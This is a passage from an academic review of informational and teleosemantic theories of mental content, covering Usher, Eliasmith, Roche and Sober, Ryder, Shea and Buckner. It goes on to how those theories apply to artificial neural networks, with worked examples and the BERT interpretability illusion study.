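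This is a different kind of error from the one the other theories try to explain. R exaggerates every time it occurs, even when there is a bee, and before the droneflies came it would have been free of error even when another insect triggered it. The theory must also explain why the old probabilities still determine R's content, and specify when the new ones take over. Dretske's learning period raised the same kind of question. Isaac calls his account of error a suggestion and leaves the full analysis to future work.

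### Positive correlation and simple models

*Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, begins with a weaker requirement, on which a belief has a proposition as its content whenever the two are positively correlated. False beliefs are then possible, because a positive correlation means only that P(R|S) is greater than P(R), and S may often be absent when R occurs.

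But a state usually correlates positively with many things. R correlates positively with bees, with droneflies and with bees-or-droneflies, so the requirement can't explain why R should mean one of these rather than another. Sober and colleagues therefore add two ideas, one about natural selection and one about how scientists choose between hypotheses.

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, develop the idea about selection by comparing two frogs. The safe frog believes "fly or pellet" whenever it sees either, and always eats what it sees. It never has a false belief, but it swallows every pellet. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets and eats only what it believes to be a fly, so it sometimes makes mistakes. Let b be the benefit of eating a fly and c the cost of eating a pellet. The risky frog does better on average if

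c × P(pellet) × P(correctly identifying a pellet) > b × P(fly) × P(mistaking a fly for a pellet)

The left side is the harm the frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the benefit it loses by refusing flies. If the frog sees as many flies as pellets, identifies each correctly 90% of the time, and gains as much from eating a fly as it loses from eating a pellet, the harm it avoids is nine times the benefit it loses. Selection can therefore favour an animal with false beliefs over one whose beliefs are always true.

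These frogs also differ in their statistics. Flies and pellets are equally likely to set off the safe frog's state, so a near tie between them gives the right result. Flies set off the risky frog's "fly" state with a probability of 0.9 and pellets with a probability of 0.1, and condition 1 favours flies. The predator that reacts to bees and droneflies alike resembles the safe frog, which is a further reason to think its state covers both insects.

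However, Roche and Sober assume that the frogs' beliefs already have contents, and selection can favour the risky frog even when its beliefs are almost always wrong. In one of their examples, five-eighths of encounters are with pellets and one-eighth with flies, and swallowing a pellet does 40 times as much harm as swallowing a fly does good. The risky frog would still do better if it mistook 90% of flies for pellets and 90% of pellets for flies. But its "fly" state would then correlate positively with pellets and negatively with flies, so on the theory of positive correlation it would mean "pellet". Roche and Sober allow that a real frog might not count as following the risky strategy if its error rates were above one half. The correlation theory needs some such limit to give the contents that their argument assumes.

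Roche and Sober distinguish what makes a state mean one thing rather than another from what counts as evidence that it does. To assess the evidence, they use the Akaike information criterion, a statistical score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit accidents in the data and predict new observations badly, so a simple model on which an animal makes some errors may predict better than a complicated one on which it makes none.

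In an invented example, a state occurs for 80 of 100 dogs and 36 of 900 other animals. The simple model has two adjustable numbers, one for dogs and one for everything else. A second model adds a third number for foxes at dusk, which set off the state on 2 of 20 occasions. The extra number raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by about 0.7. The criterion requires an increase of more than 1 for each extra number, so the researcher keeps the simple model and can treat the two foxes as errors.

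With ten times as many encounters in the same proportions, the increase would be about 7, and the rival model would have the better score. If a theory used this score to settle what the state means, more observations could turn an error into part of the meaning. Roche and Sober avoid that result by offering the criterion only as a guide to evidence. They don't answer what makes a state mean "dog".

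*Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) examines a class of theories that use only a list of possible causes and the probabilities relating them to a state. To handle the disjunction problem, a theory must in at least one case choose X as the content and reject both Y and "X or Y". To handle the distality problem, it must in at least one case choose the middle link of a causal chain over the links before and after it. Among the 8 basic theories and 240 combinations of them that Roche and Sober consider, some handle the first problem and some the second, but none handles both.

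The eight basic theories include positive correlation and a rule equivalent to Usher's condition 1. Roche and Sober assume that every cause in the chain raises the probability of the state, so positive correlation can't single out the middle cause. Condition 1 can't either, because it never ranks a more distant cause above the nearest one. The result does not extend to theories that also use something other than these probabilities, such as the biological function of a state.

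## What makes a state a representation: decoding, use and biological function

Suppose strong sun reddens a person's skin more reliably than anything else does, and strong sun is more likely when the skin is red than when it is pale. Red skin then meets both of Usher's conditions for representing strong sun. If a hot bath reddened the skin one evening, the skin would misrepresent the weather. The probabilities don't rule out this absurd result. Statistical dependence is everywhere, and a rule for determining what a state represents doesn't explain why it represents anything at all.

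Usher offers his rule only for mental states and Eliasmith applies his only to the nervous system, so neither has to accept that red skin represents the sun. But every neuron's activity depends on something, and the activity of some neurons may matter no more to the animal than red skin does.

In his thesis, Eliasmith imagines a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view, but which the animal never uses to pick out blue things. An observer could use the state to tell when something blue is there, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that the state means "blue" to the animal. He compares the state to what Dretske calls a natural sign, which can't be wrong.

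Eliasmith therefore makes content depend partly on *transformations*, the rules by which activity in one vehicle leads to activity in another. A person's "dog" vehicle might often lead to a vehicle that ascribes four legs, but rarely to one that ascribes rabies. He orders the transformations by how likely they are over all stimulus conditions and suggests that the most common ones provide something like a core meaning. The "blue" state has no such core because it doesn't lead to activity in any other vehicle.

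His description of the case leaves open whether a state must be used to have content, or only be able to affect behaviour. He first says that the animal never uses the state, and later asks how a state could mean anything if it *can't* affect behaviour. A state with working connections that the animal has never needed is unused, but it could still affect behaviour. Such a state would seem to have content, since his definition covers all the transformations that a vehicle can cause.

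Content that depends on transformations also changes as people learn. Usher cites Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's argument that people's knowledge of how their concepts are related changes a great deal during their lives, while the content of those concepts is supposed to stay the same. Eliasmith can reply that a child's "whale" vehicle and a biologist's have the same referent and may share most of the common transformations, but their contents still differ if every transformation counts.

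### The Neural Engineering Framework

Eliasmith makes the idea of use more precise with the Neural Engineering Framework, a set of methods he developed with Charles Anderson for modelling groups of neurons. In *Neurocomputational models*, Eliasmith argues that a representation requires both *encoding*, in which a stimulus makes neurons fire, and *decoding*, which recovers the stimulus, or some function of it, from the firing.

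Suppose a group of neurons encodes a quantity x, such as an object's horizontal position. Each neuron has a *tuning curve*, which gives its firing rate for every value of x. In a simple case, the curve is a straight line that stops at zero:

aᵢ(x) = F[αᵢx + βᵢ]

Here aᵢ(x) is the firing rate of neuron i, αᵢ determines how steeply the rate changes with x, βᵢ is a constant background input, and F replaces negative values with zero. To decode x, we multiply each firing rate by a weight kᵢ and add up the results:

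estimate of x = Σ aᵢ(x) × kᵢ

The best weights are those that minimise the average squared error over all values of x, allowing for random noise ηᵢ in each firing rate:

error = average of [x − Σ (aᵢ(x) + ηᵢ) × kᵢ]²

For example, let x run from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). One neuron fires only when the object is on the left and another only when it is on the right, each at up to 100 spikes per second.

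| Position | Left neuron | Right neuron | 0.01 × right − 0.01 × left | 0.01 × right + 0.01 × left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 80 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 40 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Weights of −0.01 and 0.01 recover the position. If both weights are 0.01, the same firing rates give the object's distance from the centre. Eliasmith calls weights that recover the encoded value *representational decoders* and weights that compute some other function of it *transformational decoders*. Two neurons can't compute every function well. Their best estimate of the squared position, x², is three-quarters of the distance, which is typically wrong by about 0.11. Adding neurons with different tuning curves would improve the estimate.

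Noise makes the best weights for position smaller, because larger weights also magnify the noise. If all positions are equally common and the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of 20 spikes per second, the best weights shrink from 0.01 to about 0.008. The typical error is still about 0.25, but it falls to about 0.04 with fifty copies of each neuron and independent noise. Eliasmith gives this as a major reason why brains use populations of neurons to encode a single quantity.

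No neuron has to write down the estimate. Suppose a receiving neuron j should respond to x with the rate F[αⱼx + βⱼ]. If we replace x with its estimate, this becomes

F[Σ ωᵢⱼ × aᵢ(x) + βⱼ], where ωᵢⱼ = αⱼ × kᵢ

The number ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j. A receiving neuron that should fire at 50 + 50x spikes per second needs a connection of 0.5 from the right neuron and −0.5 from the left neuron. If both connections are 0.5, it responds to distance instead of position. The decoding is therefore part of the connection strengths, and Eliasmith accepts that nobody can measure a decoder separately.

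A similar method recovers signals that change over time by placing a copy of a fixed curve at each spike and adding the copies together. Warland and colleagues used such a method to reconstruct the movements of a hair on a cricket's body from the spikes of a single sensory neuron, which carried about 300 bits per second. But a researcher's success in decoding spikes doesn't show how the animal uses them, since the unused "blue" state would be easy to decode too. Eliasmith responds by using the brief current that a spike produces in the receiving neuron as the fixed curve. This decodes less accurately than the best possible curve, but the current actually occurs in the brain.

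Eliasmith's example of a representation in use comes from rats. A rat that has wandered in search of a target can go straight back to its starting point, even if it has only its own movements to go by. Researchers describe the neurons that track its location as having a "bump" of activity, centred on the rat's estimated location. Conklin and Eliasmith used the framework to build a model of this system with 4,000 spiking neurons. When the model followed a circular path, its estimate drifted by 11%, compared with about 100% for the best earlier model, which had 300,000 neurons. Eliasmith holds that the bump indicates the rat's location both because the location causes the bump and because the rat uses the bump to get home.

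The model's success is evidence that neurons could encode and use location in this way. It is weaker evidence for his theory of content, because someone who thinks causes alone determine content could use the same model.

### Which decoding determines the content?

If an animal uses the left and right neurons to find both position and distance, we need to know which of the two the neurons represent. In *Neurosemantics and categories*, Eliasmith chooses the variable from which all the other decoded variables can be calculated. One can calculate distance from position but not the reverse, so the neurons represent position. Position and its cube can each be calculated from the other, so to decide between them he chooses the variable that belongs to a coherent and useful theory. Like Rupert, he relies on science to supply the candidates.

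Now suppose that the animal uses the neurons only to find distance. Their firing still depends more strongly on position than on distance, because it also differs between left and right. If the two sides are equally common and there is no noise, this difference adds one bit of mutual information. Statistical dependence therefore favours position as the content, even though the animal uses only distance. Distance seems the better answer if we are asking what the neurons represent for the animal. It treats an object on the left exactly as it treats one on the right, so nothing it does could count as confusing the two.

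Eliasmith's decoders also need a target, because we find them by minimising the difference between an estimate and some signal. He identifies that signal with the referent, so decoding doesn't give us an independent way to identify the referent. Suppose an animal's connections amount to weights of 0.008 in the example without noise. They compute position with an error of 20%, but compute "four-fifths of the position" perfectly. To say that the animal makes an error, we need a reason to take position as the target.

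Fodor and Lepore asked what ensures that a state's causes and use match, if its content depends on both. A state might depend on water being wet but have the use appropriate to the thought that 4 is a prime number. Eliasmith hopes that decoding will solve this problem too. He argues that every decoding is a function of what the neurons encode, so a state's use can't be unrelated to its causes. That relation limits the information available for later use, but it doesn't make the use appropriate. An animal could have connections that make it run towards predators and away from food, and its responses would still be functions of what its neurons encode.

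### Ryder and Usher on biological function

A biological function could supply the missing target. The heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. A heart that stops pumping is failing to do what it is supposed to do. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to representation. It holds that a state can represent something because it has, or serves, a function of corresponding to things in the world, and that it can fail to do so. Red skin has no such function, so it doesn't misrepresent anything when a hot bath causes it.

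Ryder's theory combines functions with learning. His dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), argues that evolution designed the cortex as a machine for building models of the environment. According to his SINBAD theory, cells in the cortex become tuned to *sources of correlation*. Dogs, for example, are the reason fur, barking and a wagging tail often occur together. The cells also come to interact in a way that matches the regularities in the world. For Ryder, each cell's function is to correspond to the source of correlation that tuned it.

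Usher welcomes SINBAD as an explicit account of how a brain could develop detectors for kinds of things, though he doubts that the cortex uses exactly this learning rule. The rule requires each cell to divide by the number of its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, and this number can change as the cell grows or degenerates. He objects mainly to the appeal to functions.

Ryder argues that a cell is supposed to make reliable predictions and can do so only because it corresponds to a certain kind, K, so it is supposed to represent K. Usher replies that if the cell's random connections before learning had been different, it could have become tuned to another kind, L, and predicted things about L just as well. The ability to predict therefore doesn't explain why the cell represents K rather than L. Usher concludes that the cell represents the items it interacted with while learning,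 and that its function adds nothing to this explanation.

This shows that the general function of making predictions can't select K. But according to Ryder's dissertation, the cell's tuning history determines which source the cell is supposed to correspond to, so the general function doesn't have to. Similarly, a photocopier has the general function of copying whatever is on the glass, and the page placed there determines what a particular copy is supposed to look like. The machine could have copied another page, but its function is still relevant to whether this copy is a bad one.

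Usher also objects to teleosemantics more generally. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, and some theories say that its visual neurons represent flies because catching flies helped its ancestors survive. But flies helped only because they were nutritious, so by that reasoning the neurons should represent nutrients. And if a frog can tell flies from mosquitoes but eats both, its states for the two serve the same purpose, so these theories can't assign them different referents. Usher directs these objections at theories that define content by what a state does for the systems that use it, not at more modest theories about innate abilities, such as detecting the direction of motion. The objections are weaker against Ryder's theory, because learning can tune two cells to two kinds of food.

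Usher also argues against historical theories using cells whose responses change with training. Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then trained them to sort by another feature, such as whether an animal had long legs. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats now responded to the new category. Usher thinks that on a historical theory these cells should probably still represent cats, whereas on his own theory they represent whatever they now respond to most strongly. He adds that if a historical theory counts only the most recent training, the cell's present performance is really what determines its content.

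Ryder's definition can accommodate the monkey example, since the new training produced the new tuning. The two theories disagree more clearly when a cell's responses change without learning. Suppose a cell has learned to respond to dogs, and an injury then makes it respond more strongly to foxes. Usher's theory implies that the cell now represents foxes, provided that no other cell responds to them better. On Ryder's theory, the cell is still supposed to correspond to dogs and is failing to do so. Ryder's description seems more natural, at least while the rest of the brain continues to treat the cell's firing as a sign of a dog.

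Appealing to evolutionary history also has a drawback. If chance assembled molecules in a swamp into an exact duplicate of a living person, this "swampman" would have no evolutionary history, so Millikan denies that it would have beliefs. Usher thinks it would mean the same by "water" as we do, as long as it could identify water as well as we can. He even accepts that someone who can't tell water from another liquid that looks and behaves the same has one blended representation of both. People who share Usher's view of the swampman have a reason to reject functions, but they still need another way to distinguish mental states from red skin.

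### Shea: correlations that explain success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that a correlation can determine what a state represents only if it explains why behaviour guided by the state succeeds. This condition excludes the unused "blue" state, which doesn't guide any behaviour. It can also distinguish cases with the same probabilities.

In the earlier example, the predator's state R occurred for 240 bees, 360 droneflies and 50 other insects. A sting did five units of harm and a meal gave one unit of benefit. If R makes the predator leave all 650 insects alone, it avoids 1,200 units of harm and gives up 410 units of benefit. Only the correlation with bees helps to explain this gain, so R represents bees, even though droneflies set it off just as reliably. If an animal has one state for two colours, and both are colours of ripe fruit, both correlations explain why it finds food, and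 the state can represent both. Appealing to success may also help with the distality problem, since the predator gains by avoiding the bee itself rather than the light it reflects.

However, this approach requires us to decide what counts as success and how to describe its causes. "Stinging insect" explains the predator's gain at least as well as "bee" does, and the same problem arises with "nutrient" and "fly". The gain also depends on how common the bees are. If fewer than 137 of the 400 bees survived, the predator would lose more than it gained by leaving these insects alone. A theory based only on present success would then imply that R no longer represented bees. Shea can avoid this by including the past success through which natural selection or learning stabilised the behaviour, but then a swampman would have no representations when it first formed.

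### Buckner: where learning is heading

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains content by looking to the future instead. He begins with a dilemma for Dretske's later theory, in which reinforcement learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something useful. If "indicates" means a perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but the theory faces the old objection that learners make mistakes. If a weaker correlation is enough, the theory allows such mistakes, but a bird's feeding state indicates houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all to some degree.

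Buckner's solution relies on the learner's ability to discover its own errors. Suppose a plastic decoy triggers an animal's "duck" state. From experience, the animal expects the object to quack and have feathers as well as float. The decoy doesn't quack, so the prediction fails, and the animal may give more weight to quacking in future. Buckner defines a state's content, roughly, as whatever property this kind of learning would make the state better at indicating in the animal's present environment.

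To show how this could work, he uses Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The model is a layered network that predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. It has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it can't memorise everything and has to group inputs that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. In simple environments, the stable groups often correspond to natural kinds, because members of a kind share many properties.

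Suppose that a young animal's "duck" state occurs for 90% of ducks and 90% of decoys. Ducks and decoys tie under Usher's condition 1, so the state represents neither. If further learning would make the state occur for ducks but not decoys, Buckner's theory implies that it *already* represents ducks. The theory can thus treat the response to a decoy as an error before the animal can reliably tell the difference. The animal compares its expectations only with what it perceives now, so the theory doesn't require causation from the future. The account of error detection also isn't circular, because nobody has to tell the animal that the decoy isn't a duck.

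Buckner hopes that his theory will help with disputes in animal psychology. Hare and colleagues placed food between a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one. The subordinate was more likely to take food that a barrier hid from the dominant. Some researchers conclude that the subordinate represents what the dominant *sees*. Others think it represents only the dominant's line of gaze, the straight path from its eyes to the nearest opaque object. Dozens of further experiments haven't settled the question. On Buckner's theory, researchers would need to find out which cues the subordinate responds to now and how its expectations change after they turn out to be wrong.

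However, it may not always be clear how learning will change a state. Decoys are predictable too, since they float and never quack. Learning might produce separate states for ducks and decoys, and the present state might develop into either. Buckner chooses the stable group closest to the state's current pattern of inputs, but a state could be about equally close to both. Learning also depends on the environment, so if all the ducks left and the decoys stayed, it might move the state towards responding to decoys. The state's content would then change before its responses did.

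The theory doesn't apply to states that no such learning can revise. Buckner intends it only for flexible learners. He allows that simpler states, such as those behind a frog's inflexible responses, may get their content from evolution or simple conditioning. The theory is similarly hard to apply to a trained artificial network whose connections no longer change.

Buckner requires the error correction to be *properly functioning*, even for flexible learners. Without this condition, a brain injury that made learning increase errors could turn decoys into the content of the "duck" state. But the condition reintroduces biological function as a property of the learning process.

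## Where the probabilities come from in an artificial network

In a brain, the same stimulus often produces different responses, and both Usher and Eliasmith had such noisy systems in mind. A trained artificial network normally produces the same activation every time it receives the same input. We can still calculate every probability that the two theories use, but they have to come from something other than noise.

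### A three-layer categorizer

Eliasmith gives an example small enough to calculate in full, a categorizer with three layers, x, y and z. The input, x, runs from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01, which makes 901 possible inputs. The middle layer calculates how far x is from 2, so y = |2 − x|. The last layer, z, is on when this distance is at most 0.2. It is therefore on for the 41 inputs from 1.80 to 2.20 and off for the other 860.

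The printed formula for z uses tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 (off) to 1 (on). It works as a switch only if the S is very steep. tanh(0.205 − y) never exceeds about 0.2, even when x is exactly 2. Multiplying 0.205 − y by 1,000 before applying tanh brings the result within 0.0001 of 1 or −1 for every input on the list.

Suppose all 901 inputs are equally common. Then z is on 4.6% of the time. The next table compares candidates for what z represents when it is on.

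| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability | Pointwise information | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is exactly 2.00 | 1 | 0.02 | 4.46 bits | 0.005 bits |
| x is from 1.80 to 2.00 | 1 | 0.51 | 4.46 bits | 0.11 bits |
| x is from 1.80 to 2.20 | 1 | 1 | 4.46 bits | 0.27 bits |
| x is from 1.70 to 2.30 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.88 bits | 0.21 bits |

The first three candidates tie under Usher's condition 1, because every input between 1.80 and 2.20 always turns z on. The condition requires one class to rank above all the others, so z represents nothing if the narrower ranges are included as candidates. Rupert's provision for near ties gives a better result, since a term that applies to every tied class applies to the whole range.

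Average information picks out the right range from this table, but there is another tie. The exact value of x, treated as a variable with 901 values, also shares 0.27 bits with z. Exact details of the input usually increase the information, but here they add none once we know whether x is within 0.2 of 2.

One of Eliasmith's remarks about vehicles could break this tie. Cells in the retina can encode brightness only within a certain range. Outside that range, they respond in the same way to different intensities, so they can't carry content about those differences. Similarly, z responds in the same way to 1.95 and 2.05, so it can't carry content about which of them is present. Someone who used z to estimate x could do no better than guess 2.00 when z is on and about 5.67 when it is off, but they could tell without error whether x is within 0.2 of 2.

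We could also express the information z provides as a proportion of each candidate's entropy (its average surprisal). The exact value of x has an entropy of 9.82 bits, and z provides less than 3% of it. Whether x is within 0.2 of 2 has an entropy of 0.27 bits, and z provides all of it. Choosing the tied candidate with the highest proportion would give the intended answer, but this rule would be an addition to the statistical dependence hypothesis.

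The categorizer also meets Dretske's definition, which seemed almost impossible for a brain state to meet. When z is on, x is certain to be between 1.80 and 2.20, barring a hardware fault. But any unit that is either on or off gives the same certainty if the candidate is the set of inputs that turn it on. Both the forward and the backward probability are then 1, and the unit can never be wrong. A theory that always chose this candidate would have the same trouble accounting for error as the naive causal theory.

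### Probabilities without noise

So far, we have assumed that all 901 inputs are equally common. Nothing in the network makes this the correct assumption, and the figures change if we choose the inputs differently.

| Inputs | How often z is on | Average information between x and z | Pointwise information for "x is from 1.80 to 2.20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, equally common | 4.6% | 0.27 bits | 4.46 bits |
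| 1 to 3, equally common | 20.4% | 0.73 bits | 2.29 bits |
| Half from 1.80 to 2.20, half from elsewhere | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only 1.80 to 2.20 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row, z is always on regardless of x, so by both measures z depends on nothing, although the network is the same as in the other three rows.

There is so little noise to work with because digital hardware is designed to suppress it. Eliasmith observes that engineers keep the voltages for 1 and 0 far apart (about five volts in the chips he describes), so that small fluctuations don't turn one into the other. This lets programmers ignore noise, although the large gap uses more energy. However, some networks add random numbers on purpose, and rounding can differ slightly between machines. A chatbot usually chooses its next word partly at random, but only after the network has calculated its activations for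 the text so far.

Apart from such cases, the probability that a given input turns a unit on is either 0 or 1. Probabilities in between appear only when we group different inputs together:

P(R|S) = Σ P(R|input) × P(input|S)

If a neuron fires for dogs with a probability of 0.8, every dog may have an 80% chance of setting it off, or 80% of dogs may always set it off and the rest never do. For a unit in an artificial network, only the second is possible. P(R|dog) is the share of dog pictures that activate the unit, with each picture weighted by how often it occurs.

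Neuroscientists repeat each stimulus many times, but an artificial network produces the same activation every time it is shown the same picture. To get a probability, a researcher must therefore show it different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as dogs.

An animal with a noisy brain might mistake a fox for a dog one evening and get it right the next, but if a picture of a fox activates a network's "dog" unit, it will do so every time. The network's mistakes come from the way it sorts its inputs, so repeating the input won't average them out. Usher's rule still applies, because it only compares probabilities and doesn't depend on what makes them less than 1.

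Eliasmith's corollary, which assigns a referent to a vehicle on a particular occasion, also needs varied input, so a researcher has to choose a range of similar occasions. With pictures, the researcher can fairly easily vary physical conditions such as distance or illumination, as Eliasmith suggests. The equivalent for a network that receives text is much less clear. One could vary the spelling, the wording or the preceding paragraph, but physics gives no basis for deciding which of these changes the conditions and which changes the stimulus.

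### Why the information can be infinite

The categorizer's last unit is either on or off, but most units in artificial networks have graded activations, as y does. Average mutual information has a further problem when activations are graded.

If the input completely determines the activation, then the information they share equals the entropy of the activation:

I(X;R) = H(R) − H(R|X) = H(R)

H(R) is the entropy of the unit's activation, and H(R|X) is the entropy that remains once we know the input. Without noise, H(R|X) is zero. The measure therefore depends only on H(R), which can keep growing as we divide x into smaller steps because y can take more distinct values.

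| Step between inputs | Number of inputs | Information between x and y | Information between x and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 6.29 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 0.01 | 901 | 9.59 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 0.001 | 9,001 | 12.91 bits | 0.26 bits |

Each time the steps become ten times smaller, the information between x and y rises by about 3.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10. If x could take any value between 1 and 10, the information between x and y would be infinite. The information between x and z stays near 0.26 bits because z has only two values.

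Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the information is never literally infinite. A unit whose activation takes up 16 bits of memory can carry at most 16 bits of information. But this limit doesn't make the measure more useful. Suppose a researcher gives a network a million different pictures, and each one produces a slightly different list of activations in every layer. Then every layer shares log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, with the pictures. An untrained network with random connections could give the same figure, because it requires only that no two pictures produce exactly the same list.

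A researcher can get a useful number by *binning*, which means dividing the activations into intervals and ignoring differences within each interval. If x is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10, and the intervals for y have a width of 1, then x and y share 2.95 bits. With a width of 0.1, they share 6.27 bits. Adding random noise to the activation has a similar effect. If the noise is spread evenly over a range of 0.1, the result is about 6.3 bits. In both cases, the result depends mainly on the interval width or noise range that the researcher chose.

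The mutual information between x and y also depends on the scale of the activations. If someone multiplies y by 10 and divides the weight from y to z by 10, z still turns on for exactly the same inputs. But with intervals of width 1, the mutual information rises from 2.95 bits to 6.27.

The choice of intervals can also reverse the ranking of candidates for a single unit, even though the same intervals apply to all of them. For example, two candidates for y are "x is within 0.2 of 2" and "x is above 5". At full precision, y determines whether each is true, and it shares 0.26 bits with the first and 0.99 bits with the second. If we divide y into two intervals, separated at 0.2, it still shares 0.26 bits with the first but only 0.05 with the second.

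For a neuron, the noise sets a natural limit, since differences in firing smaller than the noise are of little use to the rest of the brain. For an artificial network, a reasonable substitute would be to count two activations as different only if the difference changes what later layers do. In the categorizer, the only difference in y that matters to z is whether y is above or below 0.2. This makes "within 0.2 of 2" the better candidate for y, but choosing it this way relies on how the network uses y as well as on what y depends on.

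### Which inputs should count?

Anyone who applies either theory to a network therefore has to choose a stimulus distribution. The main candidates are the network's training data, the inputs it receives when people use it, and a set of inputs a researcher assembles.

An invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. A network has a unit that is active for every picture of a dog on grass, half the pictures of dogs indoors, and 40% of the pictures of grass with no dog. No other picture activates it. The table gives the number of each kind of picture in three collections and the resulting forward probabilities for dogs and for grass.

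| Collection | Dog on grass | Dog indoors | Grass, no dog | P(active\|dog) | P(active\|grass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 160 | 40 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Researcher's test set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Camera in a park | 50 | 0 | 950 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

If dogs and grass are the only candidates, condition 1 favours grass for the training data and dogs for the other two collections, even though the unit responds to each kind of picture in the same way in all three. The result changes because dogs and grass overlap, and the amount of overlap differs between collections. Condition 1 was supposed to be unaffected by changes in how common things are, and it is unaffected if the candidates are uniform.

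The training data is the closest thing a network has to a learning history. Training determined the strengths of the connections, so it explains why the unit responds as it does. Usher similarly held that a cell represents the items it interacted with while learning. Taking the probabilities from the training data also keeps a unit's referent from changing whenever the network gets new users. However, engineers often train a network in several stages with different data, and someone would have to decide which stages count. The network also changed throughout its training, so the finished unit never responded to most of that data. The probabilities therefore describe how the unit would respond if the network received the data again.

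The inputs the network receives in use are closest to what Eliasmith recommends for animals, which is giving each stimulus its natural frequency. He adds in a footnote that his probabilities are real features of the world. Showing a retina only dogs would not make its cells depend most strongly on dogs, because the experiment wouldn't change the true probabilities.

This reply is sensible for an animal, whose species has long lived in a certain kind of environment, but it is harder to apply to a network. If one company installs the network in a park and another uses an exact copy to sort family photographs, each copy has its own real frequencies. The same unit could then have different referents in the two copies, even while both are processing the same picture. A network that nobody has used yet would have no such frequencies, so its units would have no referents.

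A researcher's test set avoids these problems because anyone can use the same set again. The researcher can also balance it, as Usher's neutral context requires, so that no candidate is favored for being common. But by choosing the test set, the researcher partly decides what the unit represents. If the set contained only dogs on grass, the unit would always be active and, like z in the last row of the earlier table, would not depend on anything.

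Another option is to follow Eliasmith's wording and include *all* stimulus conditions. He notes that this has practical limits for animals, since nobody can gradually turn a real dog into a cat to see how a neuron responds to what lies between. A researcher can do this with pictures by blending the two images in any proportion. The inputs would still need some weighting, however, because the set of all possible inputs is enormous and mostly meaningless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, nearly all of them gibberish. If every sequence counted equally, a unit's referent would depend almost entirely on how it responds to gibberish.

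The training data seems the best choice for explaining how a unit came to respond as it does, and the inputs the network receives in use are better for predicting what the unit will indicate to the people who rely on it. Neither reason shows that one distribution determines what the unit is *about*. If the same candidate ranks highest under all three distributions, the choice among them makes no difference, so this is worth checking.

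### One neuron and four collections of sentences

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a check of this kind on a real network. BERT, a language model introduced in 2018, converts a sentence into lists of numbers. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded 768 activations in the last layer, at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, and treated each as the activation of one neuron.

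To interpret a neuron, they looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, these sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset. In the Quora collection, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton, and someone who saw only these would naturally conclude that the neuron represents song titles. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

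The researchers then tested whether this was common. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and marked any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random *direction* (a weighted sum of all 768 activations, with random weights), and some sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

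| Sets of ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns often changed with the collection. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, whose weights are picked at random, also had a pattern 82% of the time, so finding a pattern for a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

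BERT was the same throughout, and would give the question about Eric Clapton the same activation whichever collection contained it. Eliasmith recommends working backwards from the response, which here means starting with the strongest activations and looking for the stimuli that produced them. The answer then depends on which stimuli are available. Someone using a collection without questions about songs can't discover that a neuron responds to such questions.

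Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three sources. First, the collections are so different that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations, with high accuracy, which one a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar activations to sentences about similar things, so they form clusters. Some cluster will be furthest out in any direction, so the top sentences will resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Top sentences that showed a pattern resembled their nearest neighbours more than top sentences that didn't. The difference was clear for the four collections together, but for two of them taken separately it could have been due to chance. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 in 40 sets.

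A few unusual sentences also account for many of the top places. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others held 48% of the top places. But the effect remained when the researchers removed these sentences, and even when they removed the furthest 10%.

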